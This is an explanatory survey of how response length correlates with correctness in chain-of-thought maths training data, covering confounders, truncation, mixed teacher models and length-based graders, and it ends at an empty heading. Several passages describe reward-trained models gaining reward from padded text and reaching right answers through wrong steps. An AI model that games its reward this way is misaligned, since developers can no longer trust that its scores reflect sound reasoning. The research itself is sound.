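# Response length and correctness in chain-of-thought training data: how the correlation arises and how models exploit it

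## What does it mean for a model to learn length instead of reasoning?

Language models learn to solve mathematics problems largely from step-by-step worked solutions. In many collections of these solutions, a solution's length correlates with whether its final answer is right. Part of this correlation is expected, because problems with more steps take more words to solve. Another part is unrelated to the mathematics and comes from who wrote the solutions, how the compilers filtered them and where a length limit cut them off. A model trained on such a collection learns from both parts mixed together, and can end up relying on length where its developers wanted it to follow the reasoning.

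Suppose a developer trains a grader, a model that estimates how likely a solution is to be correct, on 10,000 solutions with known outcomes. Half of them are longer than 300 words, and 80% of those are correct, compared with 40% of the shorter ones. The developer then tests the grader on two new solutions to a problem that asks for the price of 12 boxes at $7 each with $9 off the total. The short solution multiplies 12 by 7 to get 84, subtracts 9 and answers 75. The long one restates the question, explains what a discount is, multiplies 12 by 7 to get 82, repeats the multiplication in other words and answers 73. The grader gives the long solution a higher score, even though its answer is wrong.

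Calling every long solution right and every short one wrong was a decent rule on the training data. It agreed with the true outcome 70% of the time (80% in the long half, 60% in the short half) and required no arithmetic. A grader that used only this rule would look moderately competent on any new sample from the same collection.

The correlation between length and correctness could just as well have been negative. If the solutions came from a model that writes long, unfocused ones when it can't solve a problem, most of the short solutions would be correct, and a grader could learn the opposite shortcut of giving long solutions lower scores.

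### Basic terms

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and writes it one token at a time. The *chain of thought*, or worked solution, is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. The *length* of a response is the total number of tokens in the worked solution and the answer, though some studies count words, lines or characters.

Researchers still disagree about why a chain of thought helps. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) describes two possible explanations. The steps may help because of what they state, or because each extra token gives the model more computation before it answers. Under the second explanation, length itself has some value, so researchers can't assume in advance that the whole correlation between length and correctness is accidental.

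*Correctness* means that the final answer matches a reference answer, even if the steps leading to it are faulty. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models trained on outcomes, such as DeepSeek-R1, reach 80.1% answer accuracy, but only 39.7% of their solutions have sound reasoning. Correct solutions can also be marked wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a model may solve a problem correctly and still fail an automatic check because it formatted the answer differently. *Truncation*, cutting off a response at a token limit, usually makes the response count as wrong however good the reasoning was up to that point.

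In *supervised fine-tuning*, a developer further trains an existing model to reproduce given solutions token by token. Another model, called the *teacher*, often writes these solutions, and the model being trained is called the *student*.

A *verifier*, or *reward model*, is a model that developers train to score solutions, like the grader above. A *process reward model* scores each step separately. In the version that Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, describe, the model reads the problem and the solution up to a given step. It then assigns one raw weight, $l_+$, to a token that stands for "correct" and another, $l_-$, to a token that stands for "incorrect". The score of the step is

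$$r = \frac{e^{l_+}}{e^{l_+} + e^{l_-}},$$

a number between 0 and 1, and the lowest step score becomes the score of the whole solution. Length appears nowhere in this formula. If it affects the score, it does so through the two weights, which is why the formula alone gives no warning. Developers use such scores for *best-of-n* selection, in which a model writes n solutions to a problem and the scorer's favourite becomes the answer.

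In *reinforcement learning on checked answers*, a model writes solutions, a program compares each final answer with the reference, and training makes the rewarded solutions more probable. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a common method, samples several answers to the same problem and calculates each answer's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average. If two answers out of eight are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, before any rescaling.

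### Correlation, confounder, shortcut

Two quantities *correlate* when knowing one changes what to expect of the other. In the invented collection, 60% of all solutions are right but 80% of the long ones are, so length and correctness correlate. The AUROC is a standard measure of how well a signal such as length separates right solutions from wrong ones. It is the probability that the signal ranks a random right solution above a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing scores 0.5, while labeling each solution only as long or short scores about 0.71 in this collection.

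Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, define a *spurious correlation* by just this kind of gap. An attribute a and a label y form a spurious pair in their sense when

$$P(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P(Y = y).$$

That definition is too broad for solutions to mathematics problems, because it also covers "contains no arithmetic errors", which nobody would call spurious. The narrower and more common definition also requires that the feature not cause the label, even though the two are correlated in the data at hand.

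The link often comes from a *confounder*, a third factor that affects both length and correctness. Difficulty is an obvious example, since hard problems lead to both longer solutions and more wrong answers. In a *pooled comparison*, which combines solutions to all problems by all authors, long solutions therefore look worse even if shortening them wouldn't help. Authorship can have the opposite effect, when a strong model writes long solutions and a weak one writes short ones. A *within-problem comparison* removes both confounders by comparing long and short solutions to the same problem by the same model, but it doesn't remove every confounder. Wang and Reid argue that a model's longer samples are disproportionately its harder attempts, and they found that the negative link between length and accuracy fell to about zero once they compared only samples that followed the same plan.

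The sign of the correlation between length and correctness differs between studies, even on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers averaged 295 tokens and right answers 212 after a short run of GRPO, and most of that gap existed before the training. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which rewarded a model for writing at least three lines of reasoning, right answers were longer, averaging 6.47 lines compared with 5.51 for wrong ones.

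A *shortcut* is a rule that a model learns because it works on the training data, though it is not the intended skill and fails when the data change. Length served as a shortcut well before anyone trained models on chains of thought. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, examined SNLI, a dataset in which crowd workers read a sentence and wrote three more: one that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that might or might not be true. A simple classifier given only the workers' sentence picked the right label for 67% of the test set, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. Length was one clue to the label. Of the sentences that follow from the original, 60% had seven tokens or fewer, while half of all sentences with at least twelve tokens were of the "might be true" kind. Workers in a hurry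 probably made true sentences by deleting words from the original.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gathered many such cases under one name, including image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are always in the other two corners, and the network learns to classify by location. Testing it on new pictures with the same arrangement can't show this, because shape, location and the number of white pixels all give the right answer. When the experimenters move the shapes, the network's accuracy drops to chance.

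Larger language models still had this problem. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested models up to GPT-4 on the same kind of sentence-pair task and found large drops in accuracy on data designed so that shortcuts fail. The drops were generally smaller when the prompt asked for a chain of thought first. Asking for a chain of thought helps when the misleading cue is in the question, but it is less clear that it helps when the cue is the length of the chain of thought itself.

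### Changing the length while the reasoning stays fixed

A correlation in the data does not prove that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava give the example of the word "never", which raises the odds of the "contradiction" label 2.86 times in MNLI, a successor to SNLI. They edited such features out of test sentences while preserving the meaning and checked whether the model's prediction changed. Of ten features that correlated with a label, BERT, an older language model, depended on nine, and the closely related RoBERTa on six. Both had trained on the same data, so the correlations alone could not show which features each model relied on.

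The same idea applies to length. A developer can lengthen or shorten a solution without changing its reasoning or answer, then check whether the model's output changes. Text added only to lengthen a solution is called *padding*. In the invented case, the developer would pad the short right solution with restatements and cut the long wrong one to its two lines of arithmetic. A grader with the intended skill would score the solution that answers 75 above the one that answers 73 in every combination of lengths, while a grader that has learned length would reverse its ranking when the lengths are reversed.

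Researchers pad reasoning steps in two ways, and each has a flaw. Repeating every step word for word adds no new content, but the result is unlike most text the model has seen, and an odd score may be a reaction to that. Having another model reword each step at greater length produces natural text, but may add an explanation or a smoother style that the original lacked. Zheng and colleagues used both methods, telling the rewriting model to leave any mistakes in place. The process reward model scored the longer steps higher under both, so neither flaw easily explains the result.

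The effect of length can also go the other way. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how often reward models pick a right answer over a wrong one when the right answer is concise and when it is padded. An older model picked the right answer more often when it was padded, while several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, picked it less often.

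A failed test shows that length affects the output, but not that the reasoning has no effect. Checking that requires the reverse experiment, which keeps the length the same and replaces a correct step with a wrong one. A grader may respond to both changes, which would mean it can follow an argument but is also biased by length. This is a milder fault than judging by length alone, and probably a more common one.

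### Scoring, imitating and being rewarded

How a model can exploit length depends on what its training asks of it.

A model that *scores* solutions takes the finished text as input, including its length, and learns to predict whether the solution is labeled right or wrong. It can reduce its training error by using any property of the text that predicts the label. The star-and-moon network is in the same situation, and the fixed-reasoning test applies directly. The model also learns quirks in the labels. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that even a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first decisive error, so "correct" step labels outnumber "incorrect" ones, and that scorers trained on these labels tend to be too generous to plausible wrong steps.

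A model trained by supervised fine-tuning learns to imitate a teacher's solutions, including their length. It gets no label for right and wrong. Its training error falls when it predicts the teacher's next token, and writing for about as long as the teacher does helps with that on every example. It can therefore produce what looks like long reasoning on problems where the length doesn't help solve them. Palod (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained small models on the written-out steps of a maze-search algorithm, for which the exact number of steps each maze requires is known. On mazes unlike the training ones, the length of the models' outputs tracked the required number only loosely.

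A model trained to imitate worked solutions can also learn cues inside them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, describe training traces in which an intermediate result happens to equal the final answer, so a model can learn to copy it. They found that models trained on full traces did well on traces like those in training, but their performance collapsed on traces only modestly longer. Padding a finished solution can't test for this kind of learning, because the model has to write the solution itself. Experimenters have to vary the length of the training solutions while keeping the reasoning fixed, or, like Palod, choose problems that require solutions of a different length from those the model has seen.

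A model trained on rewards has no teacher's length to copy because it writes its own solutions. Training makes the higher-reward solutions more probable, along with all their other features, including length. If the reward comes from a scorer that favours long text, padding raises the reward directly. If a program checks the final answer, padding a wrong solution earns nothing from the check, but training can still favour length in other ways. Length may help the model reach the answer, merely accompany right answers among the samples, or change how the algorithm spreads an advantage over the tokens of a response. Checking the answer also doesn't ensure that the reasoning is sound. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) documents that models trained this way sometimes reach the right answer through wrong steps, and such a solution earns the same reward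 as a sound one.

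## Are longer solutions more often correct?

The answer depends on which solutions one compares. Models that write long solutions usually score higher than models that write short ones. But a given model tends to fail on the problems where it writes the most, and when it answers one problem many times, its longest attempts are usually wrong more often than those of moderate length. Training datasets often mix several models' solutions to many problems, so all three patterns can affect a dataset's overall correlation between length and correctness.

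### Between models

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) gave 1,171 problems from five benchmarks to eight open-weight models and collected eight answers per problem from each. Four of the models are *reasoning models*, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Two of the other four are Qwen3 models from the reasoning group, with the same weights but with the long chain of thought switched off by a setting in the prompt. The pattern is clearest on AIME, an American school competition with hard problems and whole-number answers.

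| Model | Mean tokens per answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | 17,983 | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 16,058 | 72.2% |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | 15,914 | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 14,535 | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 5,005 | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 3,124 | 22.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1,911 | 23.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1,527 | 20.3% |

Across all eight rows of the table, models that write more tokens tend to be more accurate, but this doesn't hold within either half. The two reasoning models that wrote the most were the two least accurate of their group, and the model that wrote the most in the lower half was the least accurate there. The positive correlation comes almost entirely from whether a model writes a long chain of thought at all. Such a chain can contain checks and fresh attempts that a short solution lacks, so the table doesn't show that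 extra tokens help by themselves.

The better of two closely related models can write longer solutions on one dataset and shorter ones on another. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) compared R1-Distill, a small model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, with DeepScaleR, which another team made by training R1-Distill further with reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR did better on both datasets. It got 64% of GSM8K questions right in all ten attempts, compared with 28% for R1-Distill, and 71% compared with 47% on MATH, a collection of harder competition problems. On the questions that both models always got right, DeepScaleR's solutions were longer on GSM8K, averaging 1,015 tokens to R1-Distill's 597, but shorter on MATH, averaging 1,691 tokens to 2,323.

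### Between problems

Su and colleagues also compared length and accuracy across questions. For both models on both datasets, they sampled ten answers to each question, then correlated the average length of the ten with the share that were right.

| Model and dataset | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Mean tokens, right answers | Mean tokens, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, GSM8K | −0.53 | −0.37 | 1,375 | 3,069 |
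| DeepScaleR, MATH | −0.68 | −0.64 | 2,460 | 6,106 |
| R1-Distill, GSM8K | −0.16 | −0.22 | 667 | 842 |
| R1-Distill, MATH | −0.72 | −0.68 | 2,907 | 6,521 |

(The Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The Spearman correlation uses only their rank order, so a few enormous answers can't dominate it.)

All eight correlations are negative, but question difficulty accounts for an unknown share of them. Answers were shortest on questions that a model got right in all ten attempts and longest on questions it got wrong every time. The token limit also adds to the length gap between right and wrong answers on MATH. Su and colleagues stopped every answer at about 8,000 tokens, and wrong answers averaged 6,000 or more, so many of them probably reached the limit. The limit matters much less for R1-Distill on GSM8K, where the gap is only 175 tokens and the correlation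 is weakest.

Answers don't keep getting longer as questions get harder. On MATH questions that neither model ever solved, DeepScaleR's answers averaged 5,846 tokens and R1-Distill's averaged 6,500. The averages were higher, at 6,646 and 7,387 tokens, on questions that DeepScaleR sometimes solved and R1-Distill never did. So a very long answer is a better sign that a question is near the limit of what these models can solve than that it is far beyond it.

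In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) let most of their models write up to 32,768 tokens and counted right and wrong answers by length across six mathematics benchmarks. The error rate rose with length, most clearly beyond 10,000 tokens, and answers close to the limit were almost always wrong. The trend also held among complete answers that ended well before the limit, so truncation can't be the whole explanation. The trend was stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained by supervised fine-tuning alone.

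These counts still combine easy and hard benchmarks, so difficulty remains a confounder. Althoubi reports that Qwen3-8B with thinking on averaged 5,251 tokens on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, and got 96% of its answers right. On the harder AIME, it averaged 16,058 tokens and got 72% right.

### Within one problem

To hold difficulty fixed, Su and colleagues sorted the ten answers to each question from shortest to longest. They then calculated the accuracy at each rank r across the whole set of questions D:

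$$\mathrm{Acc}_r = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D} c_r^{(q)},$$

where $c_r^{(q)}$ is 1 if the answer at that rank for question q is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every question contributes exactly one answer to every rank, so hard questions can't pile up at the long end.

For R1-Distill, accuracy peaked at the fourth-shortest answer on GSM8K and the second-shortest on MATH. For DeepScaleR, it peaked at the second-shortest answer on GSM8K and the shortest on MATH. After the peak, accuracy fell as answers got longer. Truncation could still cause part of this fall, because answers that hit the limit are among the longest, but this matters less on GSM8K, where most answers are far shorter than 8,000 tokens.

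Su and colleagues also point out that DeepScaleR's shortest answer was right on more than 80% of questions. But on 64% of the GSM8K questions and 71% of the MATH questions, all ten of its answers were right, so any rule for picking one would have worked on those questions.

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found a more pronounced rise in accuracy before the fall. They took 50 answers from DeepSeek-R1 to each of the 30 AIME problems of 2024, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, and sorted each problem's answers into five bins by length. On a number of problems, accuracy rose with length to a maximum and then fell. To average across problems, they rescaled each problem's lengths from 0 for the shortest answer to 1 for the longest, and the average over all 30 had the same shape. The curves for single problems are rough, since each bin holds only ten answers on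 average, and probably fewer at the extremes.

The same team ran a second test where they controlled the difficulty. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to multiply pairs of numbers, using 40 pairs of each size and collecting six answers per pair. The model was right on numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong on numbers of more than twelve digits, whatever the length of its answer. Accuracy rose and then fell with answer length only for numbers of seven to eleven digits.

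He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, found a similar division in ordinary mathematics problems. They took 64 answers per question from three sizes of Qwen3 on GSM8K and MATH-500. They then expressed each answer's length L relative to the right answers to the same question:

$$z = \frac{L - \mu_{\text{right}}}{\sigma_{\text{right}}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{right}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{right}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of those right answers. A z of 0 is the typical length of a right answer to that question, and a z of 2 is unusually long for it. This makes a 500-token answer to an easy question comparable with a 5,000-token answer to a hard one.

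They split the questions into three groups by how often the model solved them: at most 25% of the time, above 75%, and in between. In the middle group, accuracy peaked at or slightly below z = 0 and fell on both sides. On the hard questions, accuracy was low at every length. On the easy ones, it was high at nearly every length, with a slight drop among the longest answers. Two small Gemma-4 models and a version of Llama fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions showed broadly the same pattern, though more clearly in some groups than in others.

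Some of this contrast is arithmetic, because the Qwen3 models got 72% to 94% of the easy questions right in all 64 attempts, and accuracy on those questions is therefore 100% at any length. The middle group is also small. Judging by He and colleagues' counts for the other two groups, it contains 20 to 82 questions, or 2% to 7% of the total, depending on the model and dataset. The rise and fall is therefore based on few questions, and length could change a model's overall score on these benchmarks only slightly. Length could matter more on a dataset with more problems near the limit of a model's ability.

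A few samples also don't reliably show whether longer or shorter answers to a single problem are more accurate. He et al. compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves of groups of 16 answers. Among groups where one half was more accurate, repeating the comparison with eight answers drawn at random from the same 16 gave the same result only about three-quarters of the time.

At the short end of these curves, longer answers are better. That may be why right answers on GSM8K were about a line longer than wrong ones in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, while most of the other results have the opposite sign. The model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, and its solutions were about six lines long. One missing line in a solution that short can be a missing step, whereas a 10,000-token answer is unlikely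 to fail for being too brief. But the comparison was pooled, and it counted lines, which depend on formatting as well as on how much the model writes. The result shows that right answers can be longer than wrong ones, but not that they needed the extra length.

### How well does length alone predict correctness?

If wrong answers are usually longer, a program could try to identify them by length alone, ranking answers from shortest to longest and treating shorter ones as more likely to be correct. Althoubi calculated this rule's AUROC, which here is the chance that a right answer is shorter than a wrong one, for all eight models. On MATH-500 it ranged from 0.838 to 0.929, which is high for a rule that ignores the content of the answers.

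Althoubi's grader compared only the final number with the reference, so it could not have created the correlation by marking answers down for their length. Truncation is a minor problem on MATH-500, where it affected less than 1% of each model's answers. It is more serious on AIME, where 11% of Olmo-3-Think-7B's answers reached the token limit and 29% were wrong.

A high AUROC across a benchmark does not mean that length can pick the right answer to a given problem. Suppose half the problems are easy, with answers of 1,000 tokens that are right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with answers of 5,000 tokens that are right 30% of the time. Length doesn't vary within a problem, so it can't help choose between two answers to it. Yet the AUROC is about 0.85, which is within the range that Althoubi measured, because 76% of the right answers come from easy problems and 93% of the wrong ones come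 from hard problems.

In *majority voting*, a model answers a problem several times and the most common answer wins, so length is useful only if it helps choose among answers to the same problem. Su and colleagues and Hochlehnert and colleagues both suggest that trusting long answers less could improve the vote. Althoubi tested a version of this idea by weighting each of the eight answers by a confidence signal, and length was one of the signals tested. No signal, including length, significantly improved on a plain majority vote for any model on any benchmark. Discarding the longest answers might still help, since Althoubi tested only weighting. But the result fits the example above, in which length identifies hard problems without helping to choose among the answers to one of them.

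Researchers disagree about where the signal comes from. In *Trace Length Is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the additional training that turns a base language model into a reasoning model. According to Althoubi's summary of their results, length had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models across ten benchmarks of knowledge and multiple-choice questions.

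Althoubi had predicted this in writing in advance, but the prediction failed. On MATH-500 the average was 0.872 for the four reasoning models and 0.878 for the other four. The highest value, 0.929, was for Gemma-3-27B, which Althoubi describes as having no reasoning training.

The two Qwen3 pairs are limited evidence in this dispute because each pair uses the same trained weights with thinking on and off. Comparing the two settings therefore tests the effect of writing a long chain of thought, not the effect of the training. Length predicted correctness slightly better with thinking on, at 0.868 compared with 0.838 for the 8B model and 0.865 compared with 0.854 for the 32B model. The main evidence against Devic and colleagues comes from the two Gemma models.

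Althoubi attributes the different results to the format of the answers. On open-ended mathematics, where the model must produce a number, the AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965. On multiple choice it ranged from 0.521 to 0.798, which includes everything Devic and colleagues reported for reasoning models. So both sets of measurements can be right. Reasoning training may strengthen a weak signal on multiple-choice questions, while the signal on open-ended mathematics is strong without it.

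Format could matter in two ways. First, it could affect how much answers vary in length. Althoubi argues that answers to the questions Devic and colleagues used hardly vary in length, while answers to competition problems vary widely and get longer as the problems get harder. If all answers are about equally long, length can't separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

The second is guessing. A model that doesn't know the answer to a four-option question will still be right a quarter of the time, and nothing in its output distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi derives an upper limit on the AUROC from this. Let a be the model's accuracy and c the chance of guessing right, and suppose that the model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses on the rest. Then a = K + (1 − K)c, which gives

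$$K = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}.$$

A perfect signal would rank every known answer above every wrong one but could do no better than chance on the lucky guesses, so the limit is

$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}.$$

Gemma-3-12B, for example, had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. By this formula, it answered 18% of the questions correctly without guessing, more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and no signal could predict correctness with an AUROC above 0.735.

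However, guessing can't explain the whole difference. MMLU-Pro, the other multiple-choice benchmark, has ten options per question, so lucky guesses are rarer. The limit there is at least 0.98 for all eight models, but length never scored above 0.798 on either benchmark. Most of the gap on MMLU-Pro must have another cause, such as a narrower spread of lengths, but Althoubi doesn't report how much lengths vary within each benchmark.

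The subject matter could also be responsible. All three open-ended benchmarks consist of mathematics problems, while GPQA-Diamond covers science and MMLU-Pro covers a wide mix of subjects, so format and subject change together. Giving a model the same mathematics problems with and without answer options would separate their effects.

The same difficulty affects Althoubi's finding that length transfers poorly to new data. The AUROC of length was lower on the other four benchmarks combined than on MATH-500 for every model, by between 0.079 and 0.220. For six of the eight models, this drop was the largest among the four signals compared, which included the agreement among a model's eight answers. But 498 of the 671 problems in the new set (74%) are multiple choice, so the format effect may explain much of the drop. The highest value in the study, 0.965, came from one of the new benchmarks, on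 problems from AMC, a mathematics competition easier than AIME. A developer who finds that short answers are reliable on one set of problems therefore can't assume the same of another, and a change of format looks riskier than a change to new problems of the same kind.

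## What incidental causes link length to correctness?

How a dataset is built can link length to correctness even if the extra tokens don't improve the reasoning. When a strong teacher model writes long solutions and a weak one writes short ones, the long solutions are right more often. Guesses without working have the same effect because they are short and usually wrong. Token limits have the opposite effect because they cut long solutions off before the answer. Mixing easy and hard problems does too, because hard problems tend to get longer solutions and more wrong answers. Rules for selecting solutions can shift the correlation in either direction.

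### Mixed teachers

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 solutions from a strong teacher, which gets 90% right, and 1,000 from a weak teacher, which gets 30% right. Each teacher's wrong solutions are longer than its correct ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all of a teacher's correct solutions have the same length, and so do all of its wrong ones.

| | Right solutions | Length in tokens | Wrong solutions | Length in tokens |
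|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong teacher | 900 | 6,000 | 100 | 9,000 |
| Weak teacher | 300 | 500 | 700 | 700 |
| Both together | 1,200 | 4,625 (mean) | 800 | 1,738 (mean) |

The pooled means weight each group by its size:

$$\frac{900 \cdot 6000 + 300 \cdot 500}{1200} = 4625, \qquad \frac{100 \cdot 9000 + 700 \cdot 700}{800} \approx 1738.$$

Correct solutions are more than two and a half times as long as incorrect ones overall, although each teacher's incorrect solutions are longer than its correct ones. The wordy teacher wrote most of the correct solutions and the terse teacher wrote most of the incorrect ones, so length mainly indicates which teacher wrote a solution.

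A grader trained on this collection could learn to label every solution over 3,000 tokens right and every other solution wrong. It would correctly label 900 of the strong teacher's solutions and 700 of the weak teacher's, or 80% of the total, compared with 60% for always answering "right". But the rule can't help choose among one teacher's answers, because it gives them all the same label. A grader whose score rises with length does worse at this, because it always scores a wrong solution above a right one by the same teacher. Its AUROC is about 0.66 on the pooled data and 0 within each teacher.

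Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that appears across groups disappears or reverses within each group. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found a case where the trend disappears. It measured how confident models were in their answers, and how much those answers depended on the chain of thought, in a range of languages. Answers depended more on the chain of thought in languages where average confidence was lower, with a correlation of −0.97, but within a single language the correlation was −0.01. A cause that acts on a whole language, or on everything one teacher writes, creates differences between groups but not the same differences within them.

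Pooling questions of different difficulty can also hide a correlation. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found no significant correlation between length and correctness for Claude 3.7 across all of GPQA, but found one among the hard graduate-level questions.

The pattern within each teacher in the example is realistic. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 150 mathematics problems from two small models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, then kept the problems that had both right and wrong answers. On the same problem, wrong answers averaged 5,541 tokens longer than right ones for the smaller model and 5,910 tokens longer for the larger.

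Real teacher models can also differ greatly in response length. *Learning to Reason* (2025) started with 300,000 mathematics problems and kept the 242,000 that both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, had solved. DeepSeek-R1's solutions averaged about 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss-120b's about 3,500. Since both models answered the same problems correctly, neither difficulty nor correctness can explain the gap.

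*Compress-Distill* (2026) reports similar gaps between gpt-oss-120b and a large Qwen model, again for right solutions only.

| Dataset | Qwen3.5-397B, mean tokens | gpt-oss-120b, mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (simple arithmetic) | 604 | 316 |
| GSM8K | 1,689 | 633 |
| MedMCQA (medical questions) | 2,015 | 1,072 |
| AQUA-RAT (algebra problems) | 3,427 | 1,166 |
| GPQA Diamond | 6,923 | 4,191 |

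The two models may divide text into tokens differently, but that can't explain the whole gap, because the Qwen model's reasoning on AQUA-RAT was also 2.3 times as long in characters.

Teachers whose solutions have similar average lengths can still differ in how those lengths are distributed. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to the same 1.89 million queries from three teachers. The solutions averaged 4,197 tokens for Qwen3-235B-A22B, 3,785 for DeepSeek-R1 and 3,757 for AM-Thinking-v1. But on mathematics, AM-Thinking-v1 wrote many solutions of under 1,024 tokens and many of over 10,240, while most of DeepSeek-R1's had between 1,000 and 8,000. If these teachers had differed in accuracy and the compilers had kept the wrong solutions, length would have helped predict correctness, because very short and very long solutions were both more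 likely to come from AM-Thinking-v1.

When training data mixes answers from different teacher models, the direction of the correlation between length and correctness depends on which teacher is more accurate. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) tested Phi-4, a Microsoft model, and a version of it trained to reason at length. Phi-4 got 78.92% right with about 379 tokens per answer, and the reasoning version got 72.23% right with about 6,066. In an equal mix of their answers, the wrong ones would be longer on average even if neither model wrote more when it was wrong.

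### Easy and hard problems

Difficulty makes long solutions look worse in a mix of easy and hard problems, and compilers alter this mix when they filter.

Keeping only right solutions biases a dataset towards easy problems, because a teacher model rarely solves the hard ones. *DART-Math* (2024) measured this in an existing dataset of sampled solutions to the MATH training problems, from which wrong solutions had been discarded. The hardest of MATH's five levels has the most problems, but over half of them had no solution left in the filtered dataset, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the dataset's solutions. The teacher was capable of solving the missing problems. With enough attempts, the models in the study found a right answer to more than 99% of a sample of MATH test problems.

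Other dataset compilers remove the easy problems instead. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, built s1K, a set of 1,000 questions. From most of their sources they dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could answer, then sampled the rest in a way that favoured longer solutions, assuming that harder problems need more tokens. They also kept wrong solutions, and by their own grading only 53.6% of the solutions in s1K are correct. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, had a model answer each candidate question in mathematics and science and kept the questions with the longest answers. They also didn't filter the final solutions for correctness.

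Filtering a dataset down to hard problems should, by itself, weaken the link between length and correctness, because the remaining problems differ less in difficulty. Combining the filtered set with an easy one strengthens the link. If a developer adds s1K to a collection of short, correct solutions, all the short solutions in the combined set are correct but only about half of the long ones are. A grader could learn from this to distrust long solutions, although the difference comes from how each dataset's compilers chose their questions.

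### Truncation

A token limit can link length to correctness even when the two are otherwise unrelated. Suppose that, without a limit, a teacher is right 80% of the time, however long its solution. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, 800 of 1,000 solutions finish, with an average of 4,000 tokens, and the other 200 reach the limit before giving an answer and count as wrong. The 640 right solutions average 4,000 tokens, but the 360 wrong ones average 6,222 because they include the 200 unfinished ones.

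*The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that with a 512-token limit on GSM8K, 99.0% of finished responses were correct, compared with 31.8% of truncated ones. A truncated response could still be correct because an automatic procedure was able to extract an answer from some of them. Difficulty explains part of the gap, since responses to harder questions are more likely to reach the limit.

Raising the limit separates the two effects, because a solution that was wrong only for lack of room can then finish. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports such a test:

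| Token limit | Truncated | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Accuracy rose by about 40 points between the lowest limit, 256 tokens, and the next, so most of the answers marked wrong at the lowest limit were merely unfinished.

Truncation often adds to the effect of difficulty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles with a 4,096-token response limit. Before training, 90% of its responses to hard puzzles reached the limit, compared with 25% for easy ones. But when *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gave GPT-5 binary additions of increasing size, truncation was most frequent at intermediate sizes rather than the largest. Excluding truncated responses would have raised accuracy at those intermediate sizes by up to 58 percentage points.

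The same thing happens outside evaluations, when people compile training data. For its OpenR1-Math-220k dataset, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) project sampled solutions from DeepSeek-R1 with a limit of 16,000 tokens. Only 75% of the problems were solvable in under 8,000 tokens, and most of the others needed the full 16,000. A program then checked the final answers. Because it sometimes misread correct answers, a language model reviewed some of the rejected solutions and recovered 28,000 of them. Hugging Face had already removed incomplete solutions, so this review could recover a finished solution with an oddly formatted answer but not one that had run out of tokens.

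Some dataset compilers discard overlong solutions instead of counting them as wrong. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) removes every response that exceeds the student model's training context, the longest text the model can process in training. This avoids false "wrong" labels but also removes long solutions that were right.

### Guesses without working

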